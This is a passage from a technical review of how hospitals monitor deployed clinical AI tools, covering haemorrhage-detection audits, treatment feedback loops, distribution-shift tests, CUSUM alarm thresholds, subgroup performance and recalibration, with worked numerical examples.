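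A larger study, *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025), applied a language model to the reports of 332,809 scans, of which Aidoc's tool had flagged 13,569. Radiologists reviewed 200 scans, and the odds of a false flag were about seven times as high on Philips scanners, which is useful for a hospital with Philips equipment to know. But Flanders and colleagues describe the 200 as a sample of flagged scans. If so, the review could not show how many haemorrhages the tool had missed.

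A sensible compromise is to compare the tool's output with the report for every scan, and have a specialist reread a batch of scans to check the reports. The specialist should see neither the tool's output nor the original report, and the batch should include some flagged scans so that the specialist does not expect every scan to be normal. Recording the size and age of each bleed is also worthwhile.

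### When a correct warning prevents the event

When a tool predicts a future event, clinicians who act on its alerts can change the outcome used to judge it. A tool that detects haemorrhage avoids this problem because the haemorrhage is already present when the patient is scanned. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, each with a 60% chance of septic shock under standard care. Clinicians treat 80 of them early, which halves their risk. Shock then occurs in 12 of the 20 untreated patients and 24 of the 80 treated ones. The model estimated the risk correctly, but only 36% of its alerts appear to be right. If clinicians came to trust the model more and treated all 100 patients early, the figure would drop to 30%, and the hospital might conclude that the model was getting worse.

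The simplest remedy is to check the model only on patients who received standard care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid. Untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk, so overall measures such as the area under the curve will mislead. Monitoring has to compare predicted and actual risk among patients with similar predictions, and one of two assumptions must hold:

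- Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same other recorded traits, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
- Clinicians may pick out the sicker patients for reasons that are not in the record, but the resulting difference between treated and untreated patients stays constant over time.

The second assumption is weaker and often more plausible. If 20% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% have always developed shock, a rise to 30% would suggest that something has changed. But the same rise could occur if clinicians became worse at recognising the sicker patients. Faults also take longer to detect when clinicians trust the model so heavily that they treat nearly everyone with a high score, because few untreated patients remain to test those scores on.

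*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several further remedies. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmission within 30 days, where the treatment is a follow-up appointment.

| Remedy | How it works | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise treatment | Chance decides who gets an appointment, and patients whose assignment was unlikely count for more | Every patient has some chance of each option | Some patients miss care that a clinician would have chosen |
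| Model treatment decisions | Researchers estimate each patient's chance of treatment from clinicians' past behaviour | As above, and the records contain everything that affects both treatment and outcome | A preliminary study, and assumptions that nobody can verify |
| Choose a different measure | Monitoring looks for over-confident predictions in any subgroup, given the treatment each patient received | Complete records, unless treatment is randomised | A result that is harder to interpret |

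In simulations, a method that ignored treatment raised the alarm fastest when risk changed for all patients but was among the slowest in some other situations. Among the methods that accounted for treatment, checking for over-confident predictions was consistently the most likely to detect a change. Randomising treatment helped only in some situations. These results are encouraging for hospitals that can't randomise, but the simulated subgroups made up 35% to 40% of patients, and detection would take longer in a subgroup of 12%.

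Instead of randomising treatment, a hospital could withhold a random share of alerts and leave clinicians free to treat as they see fit. Feng and colleagues mention designs of this kind only as a subject for future work. The harm to patients can be large. If the hospital withheld 50 alerts for patients like those in the sepsis example, and none of them received early treatment, about 30 would go into shock instead of 18. The hospital would learn that the alerts were between 46% and 72% accurate, but there could be up to 12 extra cases of shock.

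Withholding alerts is hard to justify when early treatment is known to save lives, but easier when nobody knows whether acting on them helps, as with some follow-up appointments. A silent trial before launch also provides outcomes that the alerts have not affected, and a hospital should keep those results as a baseline.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods try to estimate accuracy without obtaining outcomes. If a tool is well calibrated, its predicted risks add up to the expected number of cases. At the hypothetical hospital, the unflagged scans have predicted risks of 5% (800 scans) and 0.3% (3,525 scans), which add up to about 51 missed haemorrhages, very close to the actual 50. For the flagged scans, where the tool is poorly calibrated, the sum would be much too high. The method therefore depends on good calibration, which concept drift can destroy.

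In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) developed a method that works with commercial tools that show only a yes or no. They trained five other models to detect haemorrhages, using up to 18,370 scans from a public collection. Each model analyses the same scan as the commercial tool, and the number of models whose results match the tool's indicates how far to trust its answer.

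They tested this on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of which showed a haemorrhage, with an FDA-cleared tool:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Agreement among the models helps predict whether the tool is right. The tool was right on 91% of scans when all five models agreed with it and on 65% of the others. The paper describes the 138 scans on which the tool and all five models were wrong as a small share of the total, but they make up 23% of the tool's errors. The counts imply that the tool missed 532 haemorrhages and that all five models also missed 117 of these. Most of the shared errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled blood. A radiologist could easily misread the same scans, and would be less likely to take a second look if the tool and all five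 models agreed.

The method was also better at catching false flags than missed bleeds. When 5% of scans showed a haemorrhage, double-checking the doubtful flags would have improved the accuracy of the tool's positive results by 38%, with unnecessary reviews on 0.14% of scans. For negative results, the improvement would have been 0.41%, with unnecessary reviews on 1.4% of scans. These estimates assume that radiologists are always right on the second look.

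Fang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a hospital could track agreement over time and treat a change as a sign of shift. A drop in agreement would be a good reason to audit more scans, but steady agreement would be weak evidence against shift, since a new scanner might cause all six models to make the same errors. This is more likely if the commercial tool was trained on the same public scans, but its maker has not disclosed whether it was. The licence for those scans rules out commercial use, so a hospital or vendor may need its own labelled data.

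*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a Stanford HAI policy brief by several of the same researchers, acknowledges that monitoring uncertainty is only one part of oversight. Such monitoring can help a hospital choose which scans to audit but can't replace the audit.

### Monitoring generative tools

There is no single correct discharge summary to compare an AI tool's draft with. A summary can be fluent and accurate yet leave out the patient's penicillin allergy. The most reliable check is for clinicians to compare a random sample of drafts with the full records and count serious errors by type. They should review both the model's original draft and the version the doctor signed, since the difference shows how many errors doctors correct.

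Expert review is expensive, so *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes two tiers of review. A second language model grades the outputs frequently and cheaply, and people review the cases it flags. The paper stresses that the grader needs its own validation for each quality it measures.

Reviewing only the flagged cases would bring back verification bias. Suppose the hospital produces 10,000 summaries a year, and 200 of them have a serious omission. A grader that catches 80% of the omissions and wrongly flags 5% of the good summaries would send 650 to reviewers. They would find 160 omissions and never see the other 40. The hospital therefore also needs to review a random sample of the summaries that passed. A grader that resembles the model it grades could also miss the mistakes that model makes, because many language models learn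 from similar text.

Kellogg and colleagues also propose monitoring by capability instead of by task. In their example, a hospital uses one language model for hospital summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions. Each task has too few omissions to reveal a pattern, but pooling them shows that the model leaves things out when the input is too long. This is a sensible way to gain statistical power, although it has no trial data behind it. Pooling could hide a fault that affects only one task, so the hospital should keep separate counts for the riskiest uses.

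A vendor may change the underlying model without telling its customers. The hospital can watch for this by running a fixed set of test records through the tool every week and comparing the results with earlier ones. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, the hospital needs to run each record several times to see how much variation is normal. The grader needs the same weekly test, because an update from its vendor may make the measured error rate jump even though the monitored tool has not changed.

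### Missing or unreliable demographic data

Subgroup results depend on knowing who belongs to each subgroup. Age, sex and scanner are usually easy to obtain. In the data from Flanders and colleagues, only 12 of nearly 30,000 patients had no recorded sex. Race and ethnicity data are often less reliable, and skin tone is rarely recorded. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that poor demographic data can limit audits for bias.

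Errors in recorded group membership tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose sensitivity is 80% in one ethnic group and 90% in everyone else, but a quarter of the haemorrhage patients recorded as belonging to the group actually belong to another. Measured sensitivity in the group would be 82.5%, so the gap would appear to be 7.5 percentage points instead of 10, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

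Missing entries can bias the result in either direction. A patient who arrives unconscious can't answer a question about ethnicity, and may also have a large bleed that the tool detects easily. Leaving out such patients would make the tool look worse than it is. The hospital should report patients of unknown ethnicity as a separate group and calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose the tool detected 48 of 60 haemorrhages in patients recorded as belonging to one ethnic group, and 16 of 20 in patients of unknown ethnicity. If only the four missed patients of unknown ethnicity belonged to that group, the tool's sensitivity for the group would be 48 out of 64, or 75%. If only the 16 detected patients did, it would be 64 out of 76, or 84%. Both figures are below 90%, so the missing data would not explain the gap in this case, although chance might.

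When a patient's race is missing from the records, staff should ask the patient rather than guess from names or images, because guesses contain errors that may differ between groups. For a device whose readings depend on skin tone, staff can measure the skin colour of a random sample of patients with an instrument, as researchers did in the English study of pulse oximeters.

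## Setting alarms for shift and subgroup decline

Once a hospital has regular measurements, it needs a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. Monthly figures vary by chance even when nothing has changed, so a sensitive rule produces false alarms, but a less sensitive one exposes patients to a failing tool for longer. Some methods compare a recent batch of data with an older one and don't need outcomes, while others follow the tool's results case by case and usually need them.

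### Comparing old data with new

Suppose the hypothetical hospital wants to know whether this quarter's head CT scans differ from those it took when it launched the haemorrhage tool. It can run a two-sample test in four steps:

1. Take a batch of scans from the launch period and a batch from this quarter.
2. Calculate one number for how much the batches differ, such as the gap between the patients' average ages.
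3. Mix the batches together, split them at random into two new ones and calculate the number again. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Raise an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones.

The random splits show how large a difference chance alone can produce. Even if nothing has changed, the test will raise an alarm about one time in 20.

Patients' average age could stay the same while the hospital began to see more very young and very old patients. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect this because it compares the share of patients below every possible age in an old batch and a new one, and takes the largest gap. If 40% of the old batch and 55% of the new one are under 70, and the gap is smaller at every other age, the result is 0.15. But the test handles only one measurement at a time, and a CT scan contains many.

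For whole images, the hospital can train a second model to tell a batch of old scans from a batch of new ones, using part of each batch for training and the rest for testing. If the batches don't differ, the model's accuracy should be close to 50%. With 500 test scans from each batch, it would then score above 52.6% only about 5% of the time, so a score of 60% would be strong evidence of a shift. The hospital has to label each training scan as old or new, but it doesn't need any diagnoses.

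Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a measure of similarity between two scans, typically close to 1 for near-identical scans and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same source, an old scan resembles a new scan about as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 and 0.62 within the two batches and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. Analysts then repeat the calculation on random splits of the combined scans to see whether 0.12 is unusually large. They usually calculate similarity from a few hundred features that a neural network extracts from each image, or from the monitored tool's own outputs.

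### How well these tests detect shift

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tried all three methods on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. They trained a model to grade diabetic eye disease and then simulated shifts by drawing the new batch entirely from one subgroup.

The classifier detected shifts best. With 1,000 images from each batch, half for training and half for testing, it always detected a switch to lower-quality images or to patients with other conditions. It was much worse at detecting a switch to only female patients, which it missed 21% of the time even with 30,000 training images. The other methods did not detect that switch at all. Missing it would have done little harm, because the grading model's sensitivity was 66% in both sexes. Across ethnic groups, sensitivity ranged from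 50% to 79%, although the lowest figure came from a group with only 261 test images.

These shifts were extreme. A hospital's patients would not suddenly all be female, for example. When Koch and colleagues made the change in image quality milder, all three methods detected it less often.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19, in 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. They used a model that detects 14 conditions. Its average area under the curve barely changed during the first wave, but an MMD test on the images and the model's outputs detected a shift, though with a delay.

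Tracking accuracy alone therefore missed the shift. The steady figure may have been correct, with the model ranking its 14 conditions as well as before. But COVID-19 was not one of them, so accuracy on those conditions could not show how the model handled the new disease.

The test also needed large batches. When Kore and colleagues replaced part of the new batch with men, batches of 500 images never produced an alarm, and batches of 4,000 did so only when the replacements reached 40%. The hypothetical hospital would take almost ten months to collect 4,000 scans. Sensitivity also depended on which patients were added. Replacing 5% of the batch with adults aged 18–35 triggered an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. A hospital that relied on this test would be slower to notice changes among its older patients.

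The choice of time window also affects whether monitoring detects a shift. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to monitor a model that predicted death within two weeks. They found no shift when they compared all the pandemic data with all the earlier data, but comparing 14-day windows revealed one in April 2020.

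The same study shows how hard it is to guess which changes will affect a model. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage, and the monitor detected no shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. The monitor detected both changes, and the model's area under the curve fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. But Subasri and colleagues looked mainly at periods around known changes, so their results don't show how many unexplained alarms a hospital would get in an ordinary year.

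### Does an input alarm mean harm?

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a detected shift often does not mean worse performance. Its main models turn each chest X-ray into 1,024 internal numbers, and a final layer combines these into the probability of each disease. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in the final layer. The researchers made six such changes, which left every output the same. An MMD test on the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, and a test on the outputs never did.

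They also distorted the X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or brightening them. The internal test raised an alarm for 97% of the distortions and the output test for 52%. But the size of the internal shift was no better than a simple average at predicting how much the errors in the model's probabilities would grow. The average change in the output probabilities was a much better predictor. In 22 of the 60 combinations of model and distortion, calibration improved.

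No single signal was best for everything. The internal shift predicted a fall in the area under the curve better than the change in probabilities did. The distortions were artificial, and both models were weak on these images, with areas under the curve of 0.73 and 0.71. Two better models gave similar results on the main point, as they also had alarms without any change in output.

Monitoring inputs can give a warning before anyone knows the outcomes. A breast screening service may wait years to learn which cancers its AI missed, but it can compare this week's images with last month's straight away. For head CT the advantage is smaller. In the retinal study, the classifier needed only about 150 images to detect photographs much worse than any it had previously been given. The hypothetical hospital would take 11 days to collect that many scans, but ten weeks to collect the 1,000 needed to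 detect subtler shifts. By then it could have detected a general decline in sensitivity from the outcomes.

However, many shifts are harmless, and staff who investigate a dozen harmless ones may ignore the next. Input monitoring can also miss concept drift completely. If a new treatment halved deaths from a disease, patients' records on admission could look the same as before. The model's outputs would then stay the same too, although its predicted risks of death would be twice as high as they should be.

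In their position paper on statistically valid monitoring, Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change in the data, then for a fall in performance, and finally for the subgroups affected. This order saves expert time because the hospital collects extra outcomes only when it has a reason to. But a hospital that waited for an input alarm before checking accuracy might never notice concept drift. The paper's first stage includes a test for concept drift, but that test also needs outcomes. A hospital should therefore use input alarms to decide when to collect more outcomes, and check some outcomes on a fixed schedule even without an alarm.

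### Control charts

The simplest way to track outcomes is a control chart, which plots a result such as the number of missed haemorrhages each month and marks a limit. The hypothetical hospital has about 42 haemorrhages a month. If the tool misses 10% of them, the average is 4.2 misses a month, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The usual limit, three standard deviations above the average, is about 10, so the chart raises an alarm at 11 misses.

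If the miss rate doubled to 20%, the hospital would reach the limit of 11 misses in only about one month in five. Lowering the limit to nine would shorten the average delay to about nine weeks, with a false alarm roughly every four years. That is reasonable for the whole hospital, but a monthly chart works poorly for a subgroup. Patients over 85 have five haemorrhages a month, and it would take three misses in a month to cross the usual limit. If the miss rate doubled in that group, the alarm would take about 17 months on average. Because the chart treats each month separately, two misses every month would never trigger it.

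### How a CUSUM works

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries evidence forward from one case to the next. The hospital first chooses an acceptable miss rate, *c*₀, and an unacceptable one, *c*ₐ. After each confirmed haemorrhage it updates a score:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the standard weights, which are

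*W*ₜ = ln(*c*ₐ/*c*₀) after a miss, and *W*ₜ = ln((1 − *c*ₐ)/(1 − *c*₀)) after a detection

In this example, a 10% miss rate is acceptable and a 20% miss rate is unacceptable. A miss is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each miss adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the score. A detection is slightly less likely at the higher rate (80% compared with 90%), so each detection subtracts 0.118. The hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, *h*, set here at 4.

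One miss raises the score from zero to 0.69, and six detections in a row bring it back to zero. Two misses followed by five detections leave it at 0.80, and another miss raises it to 1.49. Six consecutive misses starting from zero would raise it to 4.16 and trigger the alarm. Because the score never falls below zero, years of good results cannot offset later misses and hide a decline.

At a miss rate of 10%, the score tends to fall by 0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.0367 per haemorrhage. At 20% it tends to rise by 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.0444. Standard approximations use these figures to estimate how long the chart runs before an alarm:

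- between false alarms: (*e*ʰ − *h* − 1) / 0.0367
- until it detects a rise to 20%: (*e*⁻ʰ + *h* − 1) / 0.0444

With a threshold of 4, the approximations give about 1,350 and 68 haemorrhages. Both are low because the approximations ignore how far the last miss carries the score past the threshold. The exact averages are about 1,800 and 75.

At 500 haemorrhages a year, the hospital would detect a general decline in about seven weeks and have a false alarm every 2.7 years. If the miss rate rose only to 15%, detection would take about 170 haemorrhages, or four months.

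All of this assumes that the hospital finds out about every missed bleed soon after the scan. As in the earlier example, if radiologists overlook half of the bleeds the tool misses, a miss rate of 20% will look like 11%. At that rate the score still tends to fall, and the chart may run for years without an alarm. If results take three months to confirm, every alarm will also come three months later, on top of the chart's own delay.

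The same chart can track other measurements. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study that applied a CUSUM to the MMD between old and new audio recordings. For generative tools, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge that grades the outputs. More disagreement could mean that the judge, the tool or the patients have changed.

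### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold greatly reduces false alarms at a modest cost in delay:

| Threshold | Haemorrhages between false alarms | Haemorrhages until detection | Whole hospital (500 a year) | Patients over 85 (60 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 26 | False alarm every 3 months, detection in 3 weeks | False alarm every 2 years, detection in 5 months |
| 3 | 438 | 46 | Every 11 months, 5 weeks | Every 7 years, 9 months |
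| 4 | 1,352 | 68 | Every 2.7 years, 7 weeks | Every 23 years, 14 months |
| 5 | 3,882 | 90 | Every 8 years, 9 weeks | Every 65 years, 18 months |

Raising the threshold by one point roughly triples the time between false alarms, but delays a true alarm by only about 22 haemorrhage cases. A threshold of 4 is sensible for the whole hospital.

The same threshold is too strict for the subgroup. Few hospitals need to limit false alarms to one every 23 years, especially if that means a 14-month wait in which the tool misses about seven extra haemorrhages. Lowering the threshold to 2 would shorten the wait to a little over six months, with a false alarm every three years. (The approximation, which is less accurate at such a low threshold, gives a wait of about five months.) This is still a good trade-off for a subgroup that the hospital has particular reason to worry about.

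Hubig and colleagues recommend setting the threshold based on the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period, because the average time between false alarms is hard to interpret. The gaps vary widely, and some false alarms come much sooner than the average suggests. For each setting, they simulated 100,000 sequences of cases at the acceptable rate, recorded the highest score in each sequence, and chose the threshold that only 5% of the sequences exceeded.

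They tested this on measures of hospital quality in Bavaria, in hospitals with 7, 42 or 105 relevant cases a year. The method usually kept false alarms close to the intended rate. But most charts had little power to detect poor performance within a year, and in the small hospitals most gave no alarm. A subgroup with 60 haemorrhages a year falls between the medium and large hospitals in yearly cases.

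Prathapan, a research fellow at the FDA, has presented a tool called AIM-CU that calculates a CUSUM's settings from an acceptable false alarm rate and estimates how long the CUSUM will take to detect a given decline.

### Pooling data from several hospitals

If ten such hospitals pooled their results for patients over 85, a chart with a threshold of 4 would detect a rise to 20% in about six weeks instead of 14 months.

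The pooled chart would raise an alarm sooner than a single hospital's chart only if the decline happened at all ten hospitals at once, as it might after an update to the tool. If one hospital upgraded its scanners and the miss rate doubled there alone, the pooled rate would rise from 10% to 11%. The pooled chart would then take about 15 months on average to raise an alarm, no better than that hospital's own chart. Hospitals therefore need both pooled and local charts. They should also record equipment changes, so that they can pool results from all sites with the same new scanner.

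The hospitals' patients may also differ. A hospital with more small bleeds will have more misses even if the tool works equally well everywhere. A risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for this by giving each case its own weight. The weight depends on *p*, the expected chance of a miss for that type of bleed, and *R*, the factor by which the odds of a miss rise in the shift the chart should detect. A miss adds ln(*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)) to the sum, and a detection adds ln(1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)), which is negative.

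A rise from 10% to 20% corresponds to an *R* of 2.25. For a small bleed with a 25% expected chance of a miss, a miss adds 0.54 and a detection subtracts 0.27. For a large bleed with a 4% chance, a miss adds 0.76 and a detection subtracts 0.05. The adjustment depends on how the hospital sets the expected rates. If it adjusts for age and builds a known higher miss rate in patients over 85 into *p*, the chart will treat that higher rate as normal.

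Some of the technology for pooling already exists. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a system in which each hospital analyses its own images and shares only summary results. They ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on 898 old scans at one NHS trust and 564 at another. The company that sells the platform led the study.

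The system worked technically, but the study provides no evidence on how quickly pooling detects a decline. The platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the team lost the second trust's monitoring data before analysing it. The results on changes in the tools' outputs therefore come from one trust, and without outcome data they cannot show whether those changes affected accuracy.

### Repeated looks and multiple charts

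A two-sample test with a 5% false alarm rate is designed for a single comparison. A hospital that runs it every month has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and a hospital that runs it every week has a 93% chance. Overlapping batches would lower these figures somewhat. Kore and colleagues did not correct for their repeated tests, so chance could explain some of the times their monitor crossed the 5% line.

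The hospital can use a stricter limit for each test, such as 0.4% for 12 monthly tests, or a sequential method designed for continuous checking, like a CUSUM. A CUSUM's time between false alarms already accounts for checking after every case.

A CUSUM doesn't adjust for the hospital's other charts, though, so false alarms add up. Twenty subgroup charts, each with 60 haemorrhages a year and a threshold of 4, would together give a false alarm about every 14 months, or every five to eight weeks with a threshold of 2. A hospital can use low thresholds for two or three subgroups named in advance, but using them for every combination of age, sex and scanner would cause too many false alarms.

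Luis and colleagues charted each finding that the two tools could report, looked for increases and decreases, and set each chart's false alarm probability at about 5%. They got four signals, including an increase in reports of one chest abnormality and a decrease in reports of hardened arteries. They did not correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance.

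Dolin and colleagues recommend methods related to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that keep working as new results arrive. These methods lose less statistical power than a Bonferroni correction, but they can't make up for the limited information in a small subgroup.

### Monitoring the gap between groups

As the last stage of their KAISEN audit, Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM chart that tracks the gap in error rates between two groups. They ran it on their 16 simulated diseases, each in three artificial populations, for 48 runs in all. The chart compared patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid with patients with commercial insurance. For each batch of 1,200 patients, it recorded the gap in sensitivity or the gap in false positives, whichever was larger. Halfway through each run, they began lowering the model's scores for the disadvantaged group.

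They set the threshold as a multiple of the normal variation in the gap, measured over eight batches:

| Threshold | Declines detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Batches between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × normal variation | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 59 | 10 |
| 6 × | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 27 | 21 |
| 8 × | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 11 | 52 |

The average delay leaves out the declines that the chart never detected, so it makes the strict thresholds look better than they are. At the middle setting, the worsened model would assess about 3,000 patients before an alarm. The hypothetical hospital takes seven months to scan that many. The disadvantaged group in the simulation made up about 30% of patients, far more than the 12% who are over 85.

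At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one series of simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed declines came from another. The gap happened to vary more in the second series during the first eight batches, so the rule set a higher threshold there. A threshold that works for a tool at one hospital may therefore fail for the same tool at another. Each hospital needs to set its own threshold from more than a few months of data and check it again when its patients change. These simulations can't show how often real charts would fail, but estimating normal variation from a short baseline is a general problem.

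### When performance was unequal from the start

Charts that detect change can miss an inequality that already existed in the baseline period. In KAISEN, the CUSUM subtracts the average gap from that period. The gap was roughly 20 percentage points in the simulated populations, and the chart would have raised an alarm only if it grew.

Dolin and colleagues distinguish two tests that a hospital can use. One raises an alarm if performance falls below the tool's own baseline by more than a set margin. The other raises an alarm if performance is below a fixed minimum. Suppose the margin is five points, the minimum is 85%, and the haemorrhage tool has detected 80% of haemorrhages in patients over 85 since launch. The first test will not raise an alarm, because sensitivity has not fallen, but the second will once it has enough cases. If sensitivity in younger patients fell from 95% to 87%, only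 the first test would raise an alarm, because 87% is still above the minimum. A hospital should use both tests, and apply the same minimum to every subgroup unless it can justify a lower one.

Tracking only the gap can also hide a decline. If sensitivity in younger patients fell from 90% to 80%, the gap between the age groups would close, and a chart of the gap would show an improvement. The hospital should chart sensitivity in each group as well.

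### Searching for subgroups nobody named

The Wisconsin team discovered that Aidoc's tool did worse after brain surgery only because they examined its errors. A hospital could automate such a search by having software look through combinations of traits for the group whose performance has fallen most. Dolin and colleagues write this as a problem of finding the group *G* with the largest fall,

max over *G* of (performance in *G* at baseline − performance in *G* now), with at least *r* patients in *G*

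They describe finding the affected subgroups as an open problem. It is difficult because a search always finds some group that appears to do worse, even when the tool works equally well in all of them. Suppose the software divides a year's 500 haemorrhages into 20 groups of 25, and the tool's true miss rate is 10% in every group. There is about an even chance that at least one group will have six or more misses, for a measured sensitivity of 76% or less. A real search would consider many more than 20 groups.

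The minimum size, *r*, excludes the smallest groups, but the worst group found may still look bad only by chance. The hospital can search half of its cases for the worst group, then test that group on the other half, or it can wait and test the group on new cases. It can also repeatedly shuffle the results among patients at random and rerun the whole search to see how bad the worst group usually looks by chance. Both approaches account for the search, but with 50 misses a year, neither will find a small group quickly.

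Dolin and colleagues also suggest a test that looks for any change in the pattern of correct and incorrect results across patients' traits. It could detect errors moving from one group to another while the total stays the same. The test requires outcomes for many patients, and after a significant result the hospital would still have to work out which group was affected. For a single hospital, it is more practical to have a radiologist review the missed scans every few months for common features. If the radiologist suspects a pattern, the hospital can chart that subgroup separately and test the suspicion on new patients.

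## Responding to an alarm

When a chart crosses its limit, the hospital has to find the cause, because the same alarm can require different responses. Suppose the haemorrhage tool starts flagging 18% of head CT scans instead of 13.5%. This would happen if haemorrhage rose from 10% to 15% of scans, or if the tool's specificity fell from 95% to 90%. If haemorrhage is more common, the tool is working and the hospital needs more people to read urgent scans. If specificity has fallen, a higher threshold may help.

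The positive predictive value can distinguish the two explanations. It would rise from 67% to about 76% if haemorrhage were more common, and drop to 50% if specificity had fallen. At the new rate, the tool flags about 35 scans in two weeks, which is usually enough to tell 76% from 50%. The cause also matters for automatic repairs. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that methods that correct a model for a new scanner will fail if the cause is a change in prevalence.

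### Finding the cause

It makes sense to start with causes that are quick to check and can be mistaken for those further down the list. For example, a broken data connection that loses patients' ages can look like a change in the patients, and a new way of recording outcomes can look like a change in the disease.

| Check, in order | Pattern that points to it | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed and software version | The change starts on one day, with more blank fields or scans without a result | Rerun a fixed set of old scans through the live connection and compare the scores |
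| Equipment | Scores jump on one scanner but not on the others | Compare the date with the maintenance log |
| Patient mix | The flag rate and predictive value move, but sensitivity and specificity hold within each subgroup | Compare ages, referral sources and prevalence with the baseline |
| Outcome recording | Measured accuracy changes, but scores and flags do not | Have a specialist apply the old definition to recent cases |
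| Clinicians' use | Accuracy holds, but response times, overrides or patient outcomes change | Talk to staff and review a sample of cases |
| Relation between inputs and outcome | Predicted and actual risks diverge among similar patients, and nothing above explains it | Look for a new treatment, guideline or disease |

Staff can usually check the first two rows in a day. The fourth row is easy to overlook. Dutta and colleagues found that a sepsis model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis, so a hospital that changed its definition could measure a large decline even though the model had not changed.

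Concept drift comes last because the hospital identifies it mostly by ruling out other causes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before vaccines existed to predict COVID-19 deaths. The model would greatly overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated.

Two causes can also partly cancel each other out. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, applied a score built on a 2015 survey of US school students to four later surveys. By 2023, changes in the students' answers would have raised the expected rate of suicide attempts by 1.9 percentage points, but a change in the relation between answers and attempts lowered it by 1.0. The overall rate rose by 0.9 points, and someone who looked only at that figure would have missed both changes.

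### Six responses

| Response | Data needed | Speed | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the feed | Logs and test scans | Hours to days | A hasty repair can introduce another fault |
| Change the threshold | Recent scans with known results | Weeks | More misses or more false flags, possibly in another subgroup |
| Recalibrate | Perhaps 100 to 200 confirmed cases, and patients without the condition | Weeks to months | One correction for everybody can make risks less accurate in a subgroup |
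| Retrain | Often thousands of labelled cases, and others for testing | Months | The model can learn from faulty outcomes or get worse on other patients |
| Restrict use | Results for each subgroup | Days | Excluded patients lose the benefit |
| Suspend | Good reason to suspect serious harm | Minutes | All patients lose the benefit |

The table lists responses from least to most drastic, but the most drastic are among the quickest to carry out. If a tool is dangerous, the hospital should suspend it before diagnosing the fault.

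A new threshold can help one group while making another wait longer. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 80% in patients over 85, and the hospital lowers the threshold for everyone until the tool again catches 90% of their haemorrhages. If this raises the share of healthy scans falsely flagged from 5% to 9%, the hospital finds six more haemorrhages a year in older patients. It also gets about 180 more false flags, 158 of them in younger patients, and younger patients with real haemorrhages now wait behind these false flags. A separate threshold for patients over 85 would add only 22 false flags, all in the group that benefits. The Scottish screening researchers similarly set separate thresholds for the old and new X-ray software.

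### A worked recalibration

Recalibration changes the risks that a model reports but leaves the model itself alone. Take the earlier example of label shift, in which the hospital starts to scan patients with milder headaches and the share of scans with a haemorrhage falls from 10% to 2%. Suppose the tool's risks were accurate before the change. The hospital converts each risk to odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk, and multiplies them all by the same number:

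(0.02 / 0.98) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.184

| Score | Scans a year | Old risk | Old odds | New odds | New risk | Haemorrhages expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 335 | 67% | 2.0 | 0.367 | 27% | 90 |
| Middling | 836 | 5% | 0.053 | 0.0097 | 1.0% | 8 |
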